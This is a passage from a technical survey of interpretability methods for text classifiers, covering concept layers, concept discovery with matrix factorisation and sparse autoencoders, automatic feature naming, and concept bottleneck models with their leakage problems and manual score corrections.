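Mapping a hidden representation onto fewer attributes than it has dimensions loses some information, so Bidusa and Markovitch briefly retrain the later layers to reproduce the original model's internal vectors, a step they call welding. They keep the earlier layers frozen because changing them would alter what the scores mean. The method therefore requires access to the weights and produces a slightly different model.

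Bidusa and Markovitch tested the method on a small language model with six layers and 384-number hidden vectors, using 100 attributes that a search algorithm picked from Wikipedia's categories. With one Concept Layer, attributes chosen for general text and a newly trained classifier on top, accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.6 to 91.8 per cent on news topics, from 90.8 to 90.4 on Yelp reviews, and from 98.3 to 98.4 on encyclopedia entries. But the new model disagreed with the original on 5.7 per cent of the Yelp reviews, and on 8.5 per cent when it kept the classifier trained on the original model. An explanation from the new model may not apply to the original's decisions on those reviews.

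These accuracies don't validate the names. If the 100 attribute vectors are linearly independent, $M^{\dagger}M$ keeps the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace they span and discards the other 284 dimensions. Any other 100 vectors spanning the same subspace would give the same $h'$, so the names make no difference to the model's normal output. The attributes that the search chose for Yelp include "Cuisine", "Pubs" and "Nightlife", but also "Veto", "Antarctica" and "Potato museums", though Bidusa and Markovitch describe them as fitting the domain with minimal noise. Bidusa and Markovitch didn't try 100 random directions, and Schmalwasser and colleagues' results suggest that these might have done about as well.

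The attribute names matter when a user changes a score. To reduce an attribute's influence, the layer multiplies its score by a discount factor before converting the scores back to a hidden representation. This gives $h' = M^{\dagger}DMh$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the discount factor in that attribute's diagonal entry and ones in the others. If the attribute vectors are linearly independent, the other 99 scores do not change. The discount partially erases the attribute in a model whose later layers have learned to use the attribute scores.

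Bidusa and Markovitch turned down "Economy" for an imagined user who doesn't care about cost. They show three Yelp reviews that complain about prices but at least mildly approve of the food or service. One reviewer, for example, liked the courteous waiter and the Caesar salad but complained about an 11-dollar cocktail of six shrimps. The model labelled all three reviews negative before the change and positive after it. They don't report how many other reviews changed label, or whether turning down an unrelated attribute such as "Potato museums" would have had the same effect.

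## Finding attributes inside the classifier and naming them

A developer who lists food, service and price as attributes in advance won't discover that the invented classifier reacts to the word "hour". Other methods first split the hidden representations into directions, without labelled examples of attributes, and then a person or a language model interprets each direction.

### Splitting hidden representations into parts

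Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, use non-negative matrix factorisation for the first step. They take passages from texts to which the classifier gives one label, such as "negative", and stack the passages' hidden vectors as the rows of a matrix $A$. They then look for two smaller matrices, $U$ and $W$, that have no negative entries and minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

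which is half the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $A$ and those of $UW^{\top}$. Each column of $W$ is a direction, and each row of $U$ records how much of each direction a passage contains. If the directions are $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, for example, a passage with the hidden vector $(3,1,2)$ contains two units of the first and one of the second. The developer chooses the number of directions. Because no entry is negative, directions can add up but never cancel out, which encourages solutions where each passage contains only a few of them.

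The passages can be whole texts, sentences or clauses. Only clauses would separate the soup review's two complaints.

*Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis that includes COCKATIEL, calls the method model-agnostic, but this means only that it works with many kinds of network. It still needs the network's hidden vectors, and they can't contain negative numbers. Standard BERT's hidden vectors do, so the classifier needs an extra layer that removes the negative numbers, such as a ReLU, which replaces them with zero.

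To measure a direction's influence, COCKATIEL multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random numbers, rebuilds the hidden vectors, and runs the rest of the classifier on them. The total Sobol index of direction $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the classifier's output, $M_i$ is the multiplier for direction $i$, and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other multipliers. The numerator is the average variance of the output when only direction $i$ changes.

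Suppose two directions correspond to poor food and slow service, and each multiplier is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The classifier's four outputs are then 0.20, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95, as in the earlier table. The index is 0.21 for poor food and 0.80 for slow service. These add up to slightly more than 1 because both include the interaction between the complaints. The index has no sign, so a direction that lowers the probability of "negative" can score as high as one that raises it.

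Finally, COCKATIEL deletes the words or clauses of a passage one at a time and measures how much each deletion reduces the amount of each direction. If deleting "nobody came for an hour" removes most of one direction, a reader can guess that the direction is about waiting. These deletions produce the same kind of broken sentences that make word explanations unreliable, but here they affect the interpretation of a direction, not the estimate of its influence on the label.

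### Rewarding directions that change the prediction

COCKATIEL ranks directions by influence only after it has found them. In *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that a method which ignores influence during the search may find directions that only correlate with the real cause of a prediction. Their example is a review that calls a film "a hot mess". "Hot" often occurs with "mess", so a method might explain the negative label by an attribute such as "weather", even though removing that attribute would leave the prediction unchanged.

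Their method, HI-Concept, builds on the one that Yeh and colleagues used to find attributes without labels. It learns a set of directions together with a small network $q$ that turns a text's scores on those directions, $a(x)$, back into a hidden vector. The training loss penalizes $q$ if the rebuilt vector differs from the original or leads to different predictions. It also keeps the directions distinct from one another and close to real examples. HI-Concept adds a term that rewards impact:

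$$L_{\text{impact}}=-\sum_{i\in S}\sum_x\Big|F\big(q(a(x))\big)-F\big(q(a_{-i}(x))\big)\Big|$$

$F$ is the rest of the classifier, $S$ is a random selection of directions, and $a_{-i}(x)$ is the list of scores with the $i$th set to zero. The loss is lower when removing a direction changes the prediction more.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten directions per classifier on film reviews (IMDB) and news articles in four categories (AG News). They measured how often the rebuilt vectors preserved the classifier's label, and how much this accuracy changed on average when they removed one direction. For BERT on AG News, HI-Concept preserved 99.9 per cent of the labels, and removing a direction changed the accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. The figures for ConceptSHAP (the name used in these comparisons for Yeh and colleagues' whole method) were 93.5 per cent and 4.4 points. Without the impact term,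 HI-Concept still preserved 99.9 per cent, but the change fell to 3.0 points.

The paper's most striking result is for the 2023 language model Llama-7B on AG News, where removing a direction changed accuracy by 27.8 points with HI-Concept and 2.8 with ConceptSHAP. But ConceptSHAP had preserved only 17 per cent of the labels before the removal, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

High impact could also come from the network $q$ rather than the classifier. HI-Concept trains $q$ and the directions together, and the terms that keep the rebuilt vectors realistic apply only when all the scores are present. So $q$ could learn to produce unrealistic vectors whenever a score is missing, which would change the prediction a great deal. A developer could check for this by erasing a direction from the original hidden vector, without using $q$.

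Low impact is also ambiguous, since a direction may be irrelevant or the others may make up for its loss. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, preserved 99.8 per cent of BERT's labels on AG News with ten directions. Removing one direction changed the accuracy by only 0.01 points. The ten can't all be irrelevant, since together they preserve nearly every label, but when one is removed the other nine are usually enough.

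Zhao and colleagues asked participants to predict the classifier's labels for 100 news articles. Participants were right 72.5 per cent of the time without explanations, 80.5 per cent with HI-Concept's explanations and 68.5 per cent with ConceptSHAP's. They had already seen the same articles without explanations, so practice may account for part of HI-Concept's gain.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

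$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

Each position in $z$ is called a feature, and its value for a text is the feature's activation. The matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's direction. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, and a penalty on the size of the activations keeps most of them at zero:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

A common alternative, TopK, sets all but the $k$ largest activations to zero. The idea is that a network encodes more attributes than its hidden vector has numbers, so the attributes must overlap. A longer list with few active entries may give each attribute its own entry.

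To measure a feature's influence, researchers set its activation to zero, rebuild the hidden vector $h$ and compare the predictions. In the soup example, the score for "negative" exceeds the score for "positive" by 2.94. If a feature has an activation of 1.5 and each unit of activation adds 1.6 to this difference, removing the feature lowers the difference by 2.4 and reduces the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to about 0.63, assuming the autoencoder rebuilds $h$ exactly.

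*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, June 2025) adapted the method to classifiers as ClassifSAE, which reserves part of $z$ for features that matter to the label. ClassifSAE trains a linear classifier to predict the original model's label from those features alone and penalizes any feature that activates on more than 10 per cent of the texts. Without that penalty, some features activated on a very large share of the texts and largely duplicated each other.

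The experiments covered seven classifiers, from BERT to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on AG News, IMDB and two sets of tweets. Each method extracted 20 attributes. One measure was how often removing an attribute changed the label of the texts that activate it. If the measure counted all texts, an attribute active in 5 per cent of them would score only 5 per cent even if removing it changed the label of every text that activates it. For another measure, a separate language model judged how similar in meaning the texts that activate each attribute were. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

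| Method | Labels changed, BERT | Labels changed, Llama | Text similarity, BERT | Text similarity, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 2.5% | 3.7% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% | 2.4% | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% | 7.3% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 17.6% | 0.45 | 0.37 |

HI-Concept had the most influential attributes for six of the seven classifiers, all except Llama. This is unsurprising, since HI-Concept's training rewards something very close to this measure. However, its attributes were less coherent and activated on 39 to 62 per cent of texts on average, compared with about 10 per cent for ClassifSAE. ClassifSAE also trained faster, taking 14 minutes on AG News with Llama, while HI-Concept took 84.

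Le Bail and colleagues claim that ClassifSAE had the highest text similarity for every combination of classifier and dataset, but by their own averages, ConceptSHAP was slightly ahead on Llama. ClassifSAE also penalises common features, which probably raises its score, because a small group of texts tends to be more alike than a large one. Still, some of its features capture distinctions that the dataset's labels don't make. In a model trained on AG News, one feature was about technology corporations and another about cybersecurity and spam.

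### Reading the texts that activate a feature

At first, a feature has only a number, such as 3,071. The simplest way to name it is to read the texts that activate it most. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that displays these texts with the activating words marked and lets the user type in new text to see whether the feature activates.

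The main example in the September 2026 paper is a BERT classifier for AG News. The sparse autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight of which can be active for each token. That is too many for a person to read examples of each, so SAEfarer ranks features by their relation to the classifier's predictions and errors. For instance, a user can look for features that often activate on science and technology articles that BERT mislabels as business. Some features have an obvious subject, such as sports statistics, hostages or Nintendo's game consoles.

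Kerrigan and colleagues point out that these rankings show correlation and not cause. SAEfarer doesn't test whether removing a feature changes BERT's answers.

Five doctoral students who work on interpretability each tried the tool on this classifier for half an hour. They generally liked it, but some found features that made no sense or that they couldn't activate again with their own text. Copying a few words from an example sometimes gave a different activation, because the rest of the article had also influenced the original one. Participants also asked to see whole articles. Without the full text, they couldn't tell whether some apparent errors came from the classifier or from wrong labels in the dataset.

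### Asking a language model for a name

*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) automated the naming with a method called SASC (summarize and score). SASC works on any function $f$ that turns a text into a number, including a feature's activation. It runs $f$ on the three-word phrases in a large collection of text, picks 30 of the 50 phrases with the highest values, and asks a language model to propose five names for what they have in common.

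SASC then tests each name on new text. The language model writes ten sentences that fit the name and ten that don't, and SASC computes

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^+)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{Text}^-)\big]}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of $f$ over the original phrases. If the candidates for a feature are "slow service" and "restaurants", and the feature responds to complaints about waiting, sentences about restaurants in general will activate it only occasionally. "Slow service" gets the higher score, and SASC returns it.

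Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 artificial functions, each built to respond to a known subject such as sports. With GPT-3 as the language model, SASC recovered the right subject 88 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent without the scoring step. The rate fell to 67 per cent when the phrases came from an unrelated collection, which might not contain the relevant subject. These results are from 2023, and accuracy was higher with more capable language models, so a current model would probably do better. But real features may be harder to name, because they may not have the single short, correct name that each artificial function had by design.

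SASC also generated names for 1,500 directions that an earlier study had found in BERT. In 31 comparisons with names that people had given, SASC's name scored higher 61 per cent of the time. The comparison favours SASC because it had used the same score to choose the best of five candidate names.

To test whether the names help explain a classifier, Singh and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of these directions and inspected the 25 directions with the largest weights. For AG News, 96 per cent of the names were relevant to the task (for example, "professional sports teams" for the label "sports"), but for recognizing emotions in tweets, only 35 per cent were relevant. Either the names were wrong or the classifier relied on things that don't look like emotions, and the names alone aren't enough to tell which.

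### Keeping only the features that have good names

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Dugan, McDougall and colleagues decide which features a classifier may use based on the quality of each feature's name. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, to tell AI-written text from human writing, and attached sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features each to four of its layers.

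A language model wrote a short description of each feature from ten documents that activated it to varying degrees, from strongly to not at all. To score the description, a language model read 50 documents and used the description to predict how strongly each would activate the feature. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual levels. The researchers kept the features whose descriptions scored above 0.7 and trained a sparse logistic regression on them to detect AI-written text. Each prediction comes with a list of the named features that contributed most to it.

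The training data consisted of 610,000 documents written by people and by 41 language models. On similar documents, the new, readable detector had an F1 score of 96.8, close to the original's 98.0. On a test set from different sources, the new detector scored 75.4 and the original 75.2, so both did much worse on unfamiliar text.

A detector built the same way from a Gemma model without the detection training reached 92.2 on that test set. Both new detectors have their own final classifier, so strictly speaking neither explains the original detector's decisions.

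In a second experiment, on reviews of scientific papers, the names showed that some of the evidence was narrow. One influential feature, "double colons following bolded markdown section headers", activated on 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o. Others detected the word "potential", which counted towards AI, or "seem", which counted towards a human author. A person can understand each of these names and still object to using the feature as grounds for an accusation. Dugan and colleagues let the detector's provider decide which features to allow.

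To check the names against the detector's behaviour, they had a language model rewrite documents to remove one named feature at a time. For the original detector's features that passed the threshold, the rank correlation between the effect of rewriting and the effect of setting the feature to zero was 0.80 on paper reviews and 0.62 on general text.

### How names fail

A name can be too broad. Dugan and colleagues describe a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the data only after "Hello", a language model will probably name the feature "Tom", and the name will get a perfect score on other documents from the same collection. SASC's generated sentences could expose this mistake, since a new sentence about Tom need not contain "Hello". In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some descriptions into exact search patterns, then compared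 the matches with the activations. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Other names fit only the strongest activations. In one of SAEfarer's examples, the texts with the highest activations were all about nuclear weapons, but texts with lower activations were about international conflict in general. Another feature seemed to mean "space shuttle" from its top examples, but it also activated weakly on the verb "shuttled". A name based on the top 50 phrases tends to have this flaw. If the explanation of a review lists "slow service" because of a weak activation, the review may not mention service at all. Choosing examples from every level of activation, as Dugan and colleagues do, makes such a name less likely to be accepted.

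A feature can also have several unrelated meanings. For example, one feature might respond equally to complaints about waiting and complaints about prices. SASC might name it "slow service" and write ten sentences about slow service, all of which activate the feature. The name would then score highly despite covering only half of the feature's behaviour, because SASC never checks what else activates it. Using the name to predict activations for real documents would reveal the problem, since complaints about prices would have high activations that the name doesn't predict.

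### Naming a label from the outputs alone

Label forensics applies the same kind of inference to a classifier's labels. If a classifier returns "label 0" or "label 1" with no documentation, an auditor has to infer from the outputs what each label means.

SASC could name an attribute the classifier uses if the classifier returns probabilities, because SASC needs a function that turns a text into a number, and the probability of label 1 is such a function. The auditor would collect the phrases with the highest probabilities, ask a language model for possible names, and test those names on new sentences. If the classifier returns only labels, thousands of phrases may all get label 1, and the auditor can't rank them to find a name. The auditor can still test a guess by comparing how often sentences that fit it and sentences that don't get label 1. In both cases, the name depends on which texts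 the auditor tries.

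## Classifiers retrained to decide through attributes

A concept bottleneck model predicts its label only from attribute scores. Models of this kind existed before neural networks overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on images. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one number per attribute, and trained those numbers to match people's attribute labels. The layers after it received only these numbers.

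For the soup review, the model would first compute scores for poor food and slow service, and then perhaps

$$p(\text{negative}) = \sigma(-1.39 + 1.39\,a_{\text{food}} + 2.48\,a_{\text{service}})$$

The attribute surrogate described earlier used the same formula to imitate a classifier, but here the formula is the classifier's last step. If both scores are 1, the model returns 0.92, and the two contributions account for that number exactly.

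### Three ways to train it

The model combines a function $a$ that turns a text into attribute scores with a function $u$ that turns those scores into a label. Each training text needs a label $y_i$ and attribute labels $c_{ik}$. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to fit the two functions, using a loss $L_Y$ for the label and a loss $L_k$ for each attribute $k$.

Independent training fits each part to the correct labels, without reference to the other part:

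$$\min_u \sum_i L_Y\big(u(c_i),y_i\big), \qquad \min_a \sum_{i,k} L_k\big(a_k(x_i),c_{ik}\big)$$

Sequential training fits $a$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits $u$ to the scores that $a$ produces:

$$\min_u \sum_i L_Y\big(u(a(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

Joint training fits both parts together:

$$\min_{a,u} \sum_i \Big[L_Y\big(u(a(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_k L_k\big(a_k(x_i),c_{ik}\big)\Big]$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary classifier with one narrow layer, and the numbers in that layer need not match the attributes. As $\lambda$ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

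Independent training fits $u$ only to correct attribute labels, which are all zeros and ones if each attribute is either present or absent. In use, $u$ receives predicted scores such as 0.6, some of them wrong, which it was not trained to handle. Sequential training removes this mismatch. Joint training also uses the label loss to adjust the attribute scores, which helps accuracy but can change what the scores mean.

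Researchers disagree about sequential training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls it a compromise, while Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, say it combines the drawbacks of the other two methods. Koh and colleagues' results do not clearly support either view. On knee X-rays graded from 0 to 3, sequential and joint training tied for the lowest error (0.418), followed by independent training (0.435) and an ordinary network (0.441). On identifying 200 bird species, the ordinary network had the lowest error rate (17.5 per cent), followed by joint (19.9), independent (24.0) and sequential training (24.3).

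The X-ray task suits a bottleneck because radiologists assign the grade from the same attributes, such as bone spurs. With a quarter of the training data, the sequential model did about as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. The list of 112 bird attributes apparently leaves out more of what distinguishes one species from another than the X-ray attributes leave out of what determines the grade.

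### When a replacement will do

A bottleneck model explains only its own decisions, not those of the classifier it replaces. Replacing a classifier is therefore reasonable when the decisions have yet to be made and the owner is free to choose the model. It can also improve the decisions. Koh and colleagues trained models on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched their species, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7 per cent, while the joint and independent bottleneck models had errors of 48.2 per cent. Attributes such as wing colour occur in many species, so they appear against many backgrounds, and the model is less likely to associate them with any one. A bottleneck might likewise stop the invented review classifier from reacting to "hour", provided that the labelled examples include favourable reviews of long lunches. Koh and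 colleagues warn that they wouldn't expect this benefit from an arbitrary set of attributes.

Retraining also produces more accurate attribute scores than a probe. On the birds, linear probes of the ordinary network got 9 per cent of the attributes wrong, and the bottleneck models got about 3 per cent wrong. The lower error helps someone who wants a readable model, but the probe's result may be more informative for someone studying the original network, since that network may not represent those attributes clearly.

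### How text models get their attributes

Some reviews come with attribute labels already attached. Liu, Yin and Wang (2018), in *Towards Explainable NLP*, used airline reviews whose authors had rated seats, staff, food, in-flight environment and value for money from 0 to 5, and the whole flight from 1 to 10. Their generative explanation framework predicts all six ratings from the text. To keep them consistent, it uses a second classifier, trained beforehand to predict the overall rating from the five detailed ones, and increases the training loss by a factor that depends on

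$$|p_{\text{pred.\ ratings}}-p_{\text{true ratings}}|+|p_{\text{pred.\ ratings}}-p_{\text{text}}|$$

Each $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct overall rating. The first two come from the second classifier, one using the predicted detailed ratings and one using the true ones, and the third comes from the main model.

This is not a strict bottleneck, because the main model predicts the overall rating from its hidden representation of the text, so changing the predicted rating for food would not change the overall rating. The networks were of a kind that predates BERT. With the framework, one of them predicted the exact overall rating 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 38.1 without it, and the five detailed ratings between 42 and 53 per cent of the time. The second classifier reached 45.0 per cent when it received the true detailed ratings. The ratings people gave were therefore better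 evidence than the text, but a strict bottleneck would have had to use predicted ratings, which were wrong about half the time.

Most texts have no such ratings, so later systems rely on language models. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) describes three of them. C3M starts from attributes that people have labelled and adds more from ChatGPT. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to propose attributes, concentrating on texts that the current model gets wrong. Each decision also requires a call to GPT-4 to score the new text, and this scoring step is as opaque as GPT-4 itself. CB-LLM asks ChatGPT for candidate attributes and uses an embedding model, which needs less compute, to score how close each text is to each attribute.

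These methods can produce long lists of attributes, so Bhan and colleagues designed CT-CBM to find a short list that is still sufficient. A language model with 9 billion parameters identifies the topics of each text, and a clustering step groups similar topics into candidate attributes. CT-CBM ranks each candidate by its influence on an existing classifier multiplied by how well a linear rule can detect it in the hidden representation. It starts with enough attributes to cover 99 per cent of the training texts. It then trains two models, one that uses only the attributes and one that also has a direct connection from the hidden representation to the label. It adds attributes until the first model performs at least 95 per cent as well as the second, then discards the direct connection.

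ECO-Concept, presented by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, learns 20 attributes that have no names at first. The attributes compete for the words of a text, and each one's score is the total attention it receives. GPT-4o then summarises what the ten texts with the strongest response to an attribute have in common. A smaller model uses the summary to mark matching words in 100 other texts. Any difference between these marks and the words that the attribute responded to is added to the training loss, with more weight for influential attributes. Training therefore pushes the attributes towards patterns that a language model can describe. After training, between 15 and 40 per cent of the attributes still had no clear meaning, depending on the dataset.

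LICEM (a linearly interpretable concept embedding model) gives each attribute a vector as well as a score. It uses the vectors to compute a new set of weights for each text, and the label depends on the weighted sum of the scores. A user can read the sum, but the vectors behind the weights can encode any information about the text.

### What the bottleneck costs

Bhan and colleagues trained three of these systems on top of the same BERT network. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct labels, followed by the F1 score for detecting attributes.

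| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 91.0 | 90.1 / 68.8 | 90.0 / 56.0 | 90.6 / 74.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.4 | 99.5 / 79.5 | 99.3 / 56.0 | 99.5 / 92.9 |
| Ledgar (legal texts) | 95.6 | 97.0 / 64.7 | 95.1 / 47.7 | 96.1 / 80.2 |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 / 53.5 | 57.9 / 29.2 | 56.7 / 62.3 |
| Movie Genre | 91.7 | 91.6 / 68.7 | 91.4 / 29.8 | 92.7 / 84.5 |

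On four of the five datasets, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point and sometimes improves it. On the medical abstracts, the hardest task, the reduction is about five or six points. CT-CBM used between 12 and 18 attributes, and the other two used between 41 and 78.

The attribute scores call for more caution because the reference labels come from a language model, so F1 measures agreement with that model, not with people. CT-CBM also picks attributes partly because they are easy to detect, while its rivals must detect every attribute on the list. When CT-CBM and C3M both used the topics that CT-CBM's cheaper labelling step had found in AG News, CT-CBM scored 52.1 and C3M scored 54.8.

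Results with existing attribute labels are similar. On CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, Sun and colleagues report an accuracy of 68.2 per cent for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier, 66.9 for a concept bottleneck model and 69.7 for ECO-Concept. On beer and hotel reviews, the three models' accuracies were within 0.3 points of one another.

CB-LLM's result on Movie Genre is the most suspicious in the table because the model detects its attributes badly (29.8) but still gets 91.4 per cent of the labels right. The gap may be partly due to CB-LLM's graded scores, which Bhan and colleagues had to convert into "present" or "absent" for the test. But a model can also do well with badly detected attributes if their scores contain other information that predicts the label.

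### How a score can carry the wrong information

Leakage is information in an attribute's score that goes beyond the attribute's stated meaning and helps predict the label. Suppose a bottleneck model has only one attribute, slow service. Reviews are split equally among those that complain about only the food, only the service, both or neither, and all but the last kind are negative.

| Complaint | True attribute | Score for "slow service" | Correct label |
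|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 | positive |
| Food only | 0 | 0.3 | negative |
| Service only | 1 | 0.7 | negative |
| Both | 1 | 0.9 | negative |

With a cut-off of one half, the score detects slow service perfectly, but it is also 0.2 higher whenever the food was bad. A final layer given only the true attribute could get at most 75 per cent of the labels right, because it couldn't separate the first two rows. A final layer given the score can get them all right by labelling everything above 0.2 negative. For a review whose only complaint is cold soup, the explanation would be "slow service: 0.3", although the service was fine.

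Joint training rewards this because raising the score of the food-only reviews from 0.1 to 0.3 adds little to the attribute loss and corrects a quarter of the labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found the effect by comparing models with a single attribute against a model that received only that attribute's true value. The jointly trained model learned information about the label beyond the attribute, while the independent and sequential models did about as well as the model given the true value.

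Training the attribute mapping separately from the final layer removes the reward for leaking, but leakage can still occur. For example, a mapping trained only to detect slow service may give middling scores when the reviewer also praises the food. A final layer fitted to those scores can then use a middling score as a sign of good food.

Moreau and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, $I$, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For attribute $k$, with true value $c_k$ and predicted score $a_k$, they calculate

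$$\mathrm{CTL}_k=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(a_k;y)-I(c_k;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. In the example, $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. The true attribute provides 0.31 bits about the label and the leaky score provides all 0.81, so the measure is $0.50/0.81\approx0.62$. A second measure applies the same comparison to pairs of attributes and detects scores that share more information than the true attributes do.

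A value of zero doesn't prove that a score measures the attribute it is named after. If the score named "slow service" recorded poor food instead, it would also provide 0.31 bits, because the two complaints predict the label equally well here. The measure would then be zero despite the wrong name, so it is useful only alongside the accuracy of attribute detection. It is also calculated for one score at a time and can miss information that several scores carry in combination.

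### Remedies for leakage

One remedy is to remove the differences between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.9, which carry the extra information in the example. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) distinguishes soft scores, which can be any number from 0 to 1, from hard scores, which the model rounds to 0 or 1. Rounding the scores in the table removes the information about food, and accuracy drops back to 75 per cent. A third option is to treat each score as a probability, draw several random lists of zeros and ones, and average the resulting predictions. The average still depends on whether the score was 0.1 or 0.3, so some leakage can remain.

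Hard scores also remove legitimate uncertainty, such as a 0.5 for a review that hints at a wait. They don't help if joint training has pushed the scores of food-only reviews above 0.5, although the attribute would then be visibly wrong. The simplest fix in this example is to add "poor food" to the list of attributes, since the score leaks information about food only because the list has no attribute for it.

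When nobody knows which attributes are missing from the list, a residual channel can substitute for them. It connects the hidden representation directly to the label, so the attribute scores don't have to encode the extra information. The explanation then covers only part of the decision. Koh and colleagues add that a user can't cleanly correct one attribute in such a model, because the direct connection may also use that attribute. CT-CBM avoids this by removing the channel after training, but the model must then predict the label from the attribute scores alone.

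Moreau and colleagues' own model, f-CBM, adds a penalty to the training loss for each attribute. The penalty is the square of the leakage fraction described above, without setting negative values to zero. f-CBM also changes the final layer, because training may distort the scores to make up for the limits of a layer that can only multiply and add. The new layer passes each score through a learned curve and adds up the results. The user can inspect every curve, but a sum of curves still can't represent attributes that matter only in combination.

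The model is built on CLIP, a network that handles images and text, but Moreau and colleagues also tested it on text alone. These are the results for AG News with the smaller version of CLIP. "Label-free" is a jointly trained bottleneck with no remedy for leakage.

| Model | Correct labels | Error in attribute scores | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.6% | – | – |
| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 |
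| Label-free | 91.0% | 1.264 | 0.212 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.101 | 0.244 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 |

Independent training nearly eliminates leakage but lowers accuracy by four points. CT-CBM leaks at least as much as the model with no remedy, so a temporary residual channel doesn't seem to be enough. f-CBM leaks least and matches the ordinary classifier in accuracy.

f-CBM is likely to do well on this measure because its training minimizes nearly the same quantity. Some of the paper's other figures can't be right as printed. It reports that adding f-CBM's components to CT-CBM improved accuracy on DBpedia by 8.7 per cent, but CT-CBM's accuracy there was already 99.3 per cent. CLIP's smaller text network accepts at most 77 tokens, which is too short for many reviews. The reduction in leakage is probably real, but its size on ordinary text classifiers is uncertain.

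### Correcting a score by hand

A user who disagrees with an attribute score can change it, and the label updates. In the soup model, both scores are 1 and the probability of "negative" is 0.92. If the reviewer had arrived an hour early and nobody was due to serve them, the user could set slow service to 0, which would lower the probability to 0.50.

Researchers usually simulate these corrections by replacing predicted scores with stored correct values. In Koh and colleagues' X-ray experiments, replacing two of the ten attributes reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model had the lowest error when all ten were replaced, because its final layer was trained on correct values. Replacement slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very small $\lambda$.

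Corrections are hard to enter in some models because the final layer of a sequential or joint classifier may take raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no number obviously means "absent". Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of the training scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". When they trained a joint bird model to use probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

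The measured gains from corrections on text are modest. Bhan and colleagues report that corrections raised CT-CBM's accuracy from 90.6 to 91.8 per cent on AG News and from 92.7 to 94.0 per cent on Movie Genre. Moreau and colleagues found that corrections made CT-CBM less accurate on N24News, a set of news articles with pictures. With independent training, accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. Only f-CBM kept improving as the number of corrections grew.

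Leakage can produce such a decline. In the one-attribute example, a user who sees "slow service: 0.3" for a review with prompt service would reasonably change it to 0. The model would then wrongly label the review positive, because the 0.3 was also its only record of the cold soup. Moreau and colleagues take CT-CBM's decline as evidence of leakage. Koh and colleagues' results suggest another possible cause. The final layer of a joint model learns from predicted scores and may handle exact values badly even if nothing leaks. The two papers on CT-CBM share several authors but used different data and networks, so neither result refutes the other. A developer who wants users to correct scores should test corrections on the relevant texts before offering the feature.

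In all of these tests, the corrections come from the dataset rather than from users, who will make mistakes of their own. For the text datasets, a language model supplied the "correct" values.

### Bottlenecks at several layers

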